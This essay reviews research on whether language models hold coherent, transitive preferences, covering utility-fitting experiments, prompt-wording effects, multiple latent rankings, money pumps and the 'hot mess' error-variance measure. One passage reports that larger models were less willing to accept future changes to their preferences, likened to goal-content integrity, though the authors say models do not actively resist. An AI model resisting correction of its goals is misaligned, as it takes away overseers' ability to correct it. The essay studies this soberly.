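In each question, the researchers gave a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only one letter. They usually asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose one over the other. For example, a model might choose a kayak over a horse 84% of the time. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs, concentrating on those where the preference seemed close.

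They then looked for a utility function that would explain the percentages. Their method treats the model as if it drew a new utility for each outcome every time it chose, and took the outcome with the higher draw. The draws for outcome x follow a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the kayak has mean 1, the horse has mean 0 and both have variance ½, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula fits the model's choices as well as possible, and the means then serve as the utility function. If they also predict choices that the computer hasn't seen, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

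Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which is less than the VNM axioms require. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were more coherent by this standard. The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately, and the chance that three outcomes would form a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss.

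The researchers also added lotteries to the list. If a model maximises expected utility, its utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The average gap between the lotteries' measured and expected utilities shrank as MMLU scores rose. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, with a correlation of about −0.68 between MMLU score and the size of the gap. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances.

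Some of the improvement in transitivity may come from less random answers. Suppose a small model has a stable ranking of A, B and C, but picks A over B and B over C only 80% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. If it answers each of the three questions once, its answers will form a cycle 7% of the time. If a larger model has the same ranking but picks the higher-ranked option 95%, 95% and 99.9% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.3%. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, like the more able participants in the Danish experiment, but its underlying preferences are no more transitive.

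The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues count a model as closer to complete when it chooses more decisively, but an agent that is indifferent between two options also satisfies completeness. Researchers also can't use forced choices to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap unless they add a small bonus to one option, as in Thornley's test.

Taylor predicts that more capable agents will be more coherent, and the overall trend fits her prediction. But she attributes this coherence to the threat of money pumps, and there is no sign that anyone had been exploiting these models. Training may be part of the explanation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard training on human feedback assumes each answer has a single hidden score, which rules out cyclic preferences. That could make models more transitive regardless of their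 intelligence, though it doesn't explain why larger models do better than smaller ones. According to the survey, newer methods drop the assumption, but nobody has yet run the economists' consistency tests on models trained with them.

### Models that want similar things

The utilities of more capable models also resembled each other more closely, even when the models came from different families. This finding concerns what the models prefer as well as how consistently they prefer it. If intelligence itself were making their goals more alike, that would be evidence for something like diagonality.

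Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data. Large models learn from much the same text, so they may pick up the same values. Developers' shared wish for helpful, inoffensive chatbots could have a similar effect. Measurement error may contribute too. If randomness accounts for half of the variation in each of two small models' fitted utilities, those utilities will have a correlation of only about 0.5 even if the models' underlying preferences are identical. Researchers would need to compare equally capable models trained on very different text to find out whether intelligence has an effect of its own.

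In another experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose as various American politicians would. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Because a model can imitate someone's choices without sharing their goals, this shows that it can represent different goals, but not that it has them.

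They also retrained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It gave its own highest-utility answer to 36.6% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, before retraining and to 30.0% afterwards. Retraining therefore changed some of the model's preferences without greatly changing how often it acted on them. A defender of orthogonality would expect this, although a result from a small model is weak evidence about very intelligent agents.

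Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, especially major ones. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but the models were only choosing between descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their preferences.

### Wording and forced answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the preferences a model expresses depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They sometimes reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came last instead of first, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the models' answers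 often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries.

Similar effects appeared when the models compared job applicants' cover letters. The ratings changed with the number of points on the scale, whether the model had to give an explanation first, and whether it was playing a hiring manager or a career coach.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found that both models' utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different labels for the options, and prompts with typing errors. These results don't necessarily conflict with Khan's, because Mazeika's team averaged many answers and compared whole lists of utilities. The outcomes on those lists include receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Two lists that agree about such widely separated outcomes can be highly correlated even if many preferences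 between similarly valued outcomes have changed.

The order of the options did affect some choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the only permitted answers are A and B. As evidence, they found that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But if a small fee didn't change GPT-4o's answer, a dealer could still charge it repeatedly by always listing the swap as option A.

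Khan and colleagues also examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option. They conclude that such answers are largely a product of the test.

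Another possibility is that training has taught GPT-4o to claim neutrality whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues had already suggested that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. The ten-to-one figure implies that GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over nine Americans, whereas an agent that valued all lives equally would save the nine. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't settle which GPT-4o would do. In any case, they mainly dispute what Mazeika's team said the model prefers, rather than whether its preferences are consistent, since indifference to nationality is also consistent.

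Another of their results casts more doubt on the politician experiment. Khan and colleagues told the five models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries would. Even when a program had optimised the prompts, the models' answers differed from human answers by almost twice as much, on average, as the answers of people in different countries differed from each other. A model's imitation of Sanders may therefore differ a good deal from Sanders himself.

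### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that a model has one ranking and departs from it only through random error. If that idea were right, and every option were equally subject to error, then whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A would beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time.

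The experimenters tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two people a runaway car should hit, which joke was funnier, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The experimenters varied the wording, order and labels. In nearly every case, the choices broke the condition by more than random error could explain. When the experimenters analysed each wording and order separately, every model's choices did so on every task.

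GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

This doesn't refute the formula Mazeika and colleagues used, because that formula allows more error for some options than for others. Suppose a model's utility for A averages 2 but varies a lot, while its utilities for B and C stay close to 1 and 0. B might then beat C 98% of the time while A beats C only 69% of the time, which breaks the condition even though the model has a single ranking. But under either formula, no single ranking can produce an outright cycle like the one involving the athlete. The two studies can also agree about how often cycles occur, because cycles may be rare and still be more common than random error would make them.

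Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent. Suppose it ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Voters who disagree can produce the same cycle. The researchers think language models might resemble an electorate because the models learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values.

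They estimated how many rankings were needed to account for each model's choices. An estimate of 1 means that one ranking was enough, and 2 means that two rankings contributed equally. An asterisk marks estimates from calculations that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
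| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The newer and larger Gemma and Qwen models generally needed no more rankings than their predecessors, and often fewer. The clearest exception is Gemma 4, which needed one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. Two comparisons between model generations can't establish a trend, and the estimates are less reliable at about five rankings.

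It is also unclear whether the rankings represent values. It took nearly five rankings to explain OLMo 3's answers about city populations, which are a question of fact, so those rankings are presumably different patterns of error. Several rankings also can't be the whole explanation for inconsistent choices. Gemma 4's choices in the moral dilemmas required only one ranking, but they still violated the condition for having a single ranking.

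### Budgets and money pumps

Economists have also tested language models with budget tasks like those in the Dutch survey. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such tasks in 2023, covering risk, delayed rewards, sharing with others, and food. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so near-perfect consistency on these tasks evidently doesn't require high intelligence. Each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and, as in the Dutch survey, a very simple rule would earn a perfect score.

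*Revealed Rationality* also describes a 2025 experiment by Wen, in which assigning models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially increased their violations of GARP, the consistency condition that Afriat's index measures. In 2024, Seror applied similar tests to moral choices and found that results varied between models.

A high index doesn't show that a model is safe from money pumps. Suppose a shopper buys one basket on Monday, when Tuesday's basket would have cost half as much, and another on Tuesday, when Monday's would have cost 0.3% less. Her index is 0.997, because shrinking the budgets by slightly more than 0.3% removes the contradiction. But a trader who can trade at both days' prices could make half of what she spent on Monday by buying Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices.

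*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures utilities more directly, using the scores that models compute before they answer. When a model must choose by writing a single label, it gives each label a score, and the probability that it writes a label is proportional to e raised to that score. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model will choose A about 73% of the time. Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s, with utilities in place of the scores. The models were consistent about economic matters, but irrelevant features such as labels and positions also affected their choices.

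The formula can fit any model's choice from a single menu, just as some utility function can describe a stopped clock. It is informative only if the scores stay consistent when the menu changes. The study does not show whether the preferences would stay the same if the models reasoned before answering.

The effects of position matter for money pumps because a dealer decides how to present each offer. Memory matters too, because a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh doesn't know which options it has already turned down, so it can't follow Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps across conversations. Suppose it picked one of the three rankings above at random for each conversation, with equal probability. If the dean made each of his three offers in a new conversation, and his fees were too small to affect its choices, he would have an 8 in 27 chance of leading it all the way round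 the cycle. Giving the chatbot a record of its past trades could prevent this without making it more intelligent.

### Measuring a hot mess

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He called this the "hot mess" theory and tested it by surveying fourteen scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Some then ranked the entities by intelligence, and others by coherence. Those ranking coherence had to consider how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function, whether its goals were consistent, and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each category, entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other.

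Sohl-Dickstein describes the results as suggestive. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He also notes that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what it is doing. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of his later work, points out that the question combined how simple an agent's goals are with whether it undermines itself. A thermostat pursues a simpler goal than Google does, but that doesn't mean Google undermines itself. An agent with complicated goals could satisfy all four VNM axioms and still rank low on coherence.

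He later joined Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, in looking for a measure that didn't depend on anyone's impressions. They ask a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is defined as variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always says 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

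The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their errors. Those tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

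*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that experiments on reasoning length don't settle whether long reasoning makes models inconsistent. Even on the same question, a model may reason longer in some attempts because it was already unsure of the answer, in which case length would be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause. The researchers also found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, which is hard to explain if long reasoning by itself makes models inconsistent.

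Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but this result was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

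Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. If bias contributes 1 to a model's squared error and variance contributes 4, its error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four independent answers reduces the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence to 50%. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell as this arithmetic predicts. However, an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try it again.

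According to the critique of the paper, this measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with tiny bias and slightly less tiny variance would pursue its goal almost perfectly, but nearly all of its remaining error would be variance. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers accepted in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A reply from the paper's side added that if a capable model goes wrong, it is better for its errors to vary between occasions than for them all to serve the same unwanted goal.

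Hägele and colleagues also recognise that this reassurance is limited, because their tasks had clear correct answers and they don't think the models had been trained towards the wrong ones. If a developer trained a model on a badly chosen objective, greater capability could reduce every other source of error and leave the model reliably pursuing that objective.

### Two kinds of coherence

Mazeika's team found that larger models were more coherent, and Hägele's team found that they were sometimes less so. Both can be right because Mazeika's team measured whether a model's choices among many outcomes fit one ranking, while Hägele's measured whether its errors on a task are the same each time.

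A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its answers never vary, but a dealer can keep trading it around the cycle. Another model might have a single ranking and depart from it at random. Mazeika's method would model these departures as noise around a utility function, while Hägele's would measure them as variance if there were a correct answer to compare them with. A model might also clearly prefer kayaks to horses but give a different wrong answer every time someone asks it a hard physics question.

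Task difficulty may also matter. A model can choose between a kayak and a horse by answering with one letter, without any planning. Hägele's measure also improved with model size on easy questions, and the problems appeared on hard questions and long tasks. This fits Camara's results, in which an agent can easily compare any two plans but can't reliably find the best of a quadrillion. Taylor's argument is about complex environments, so Mazeika's comparisons test only the easiest part of it. A model could rank all 500 outcomes perfectly and still be unable to choose consistently among long plans to achieve them.
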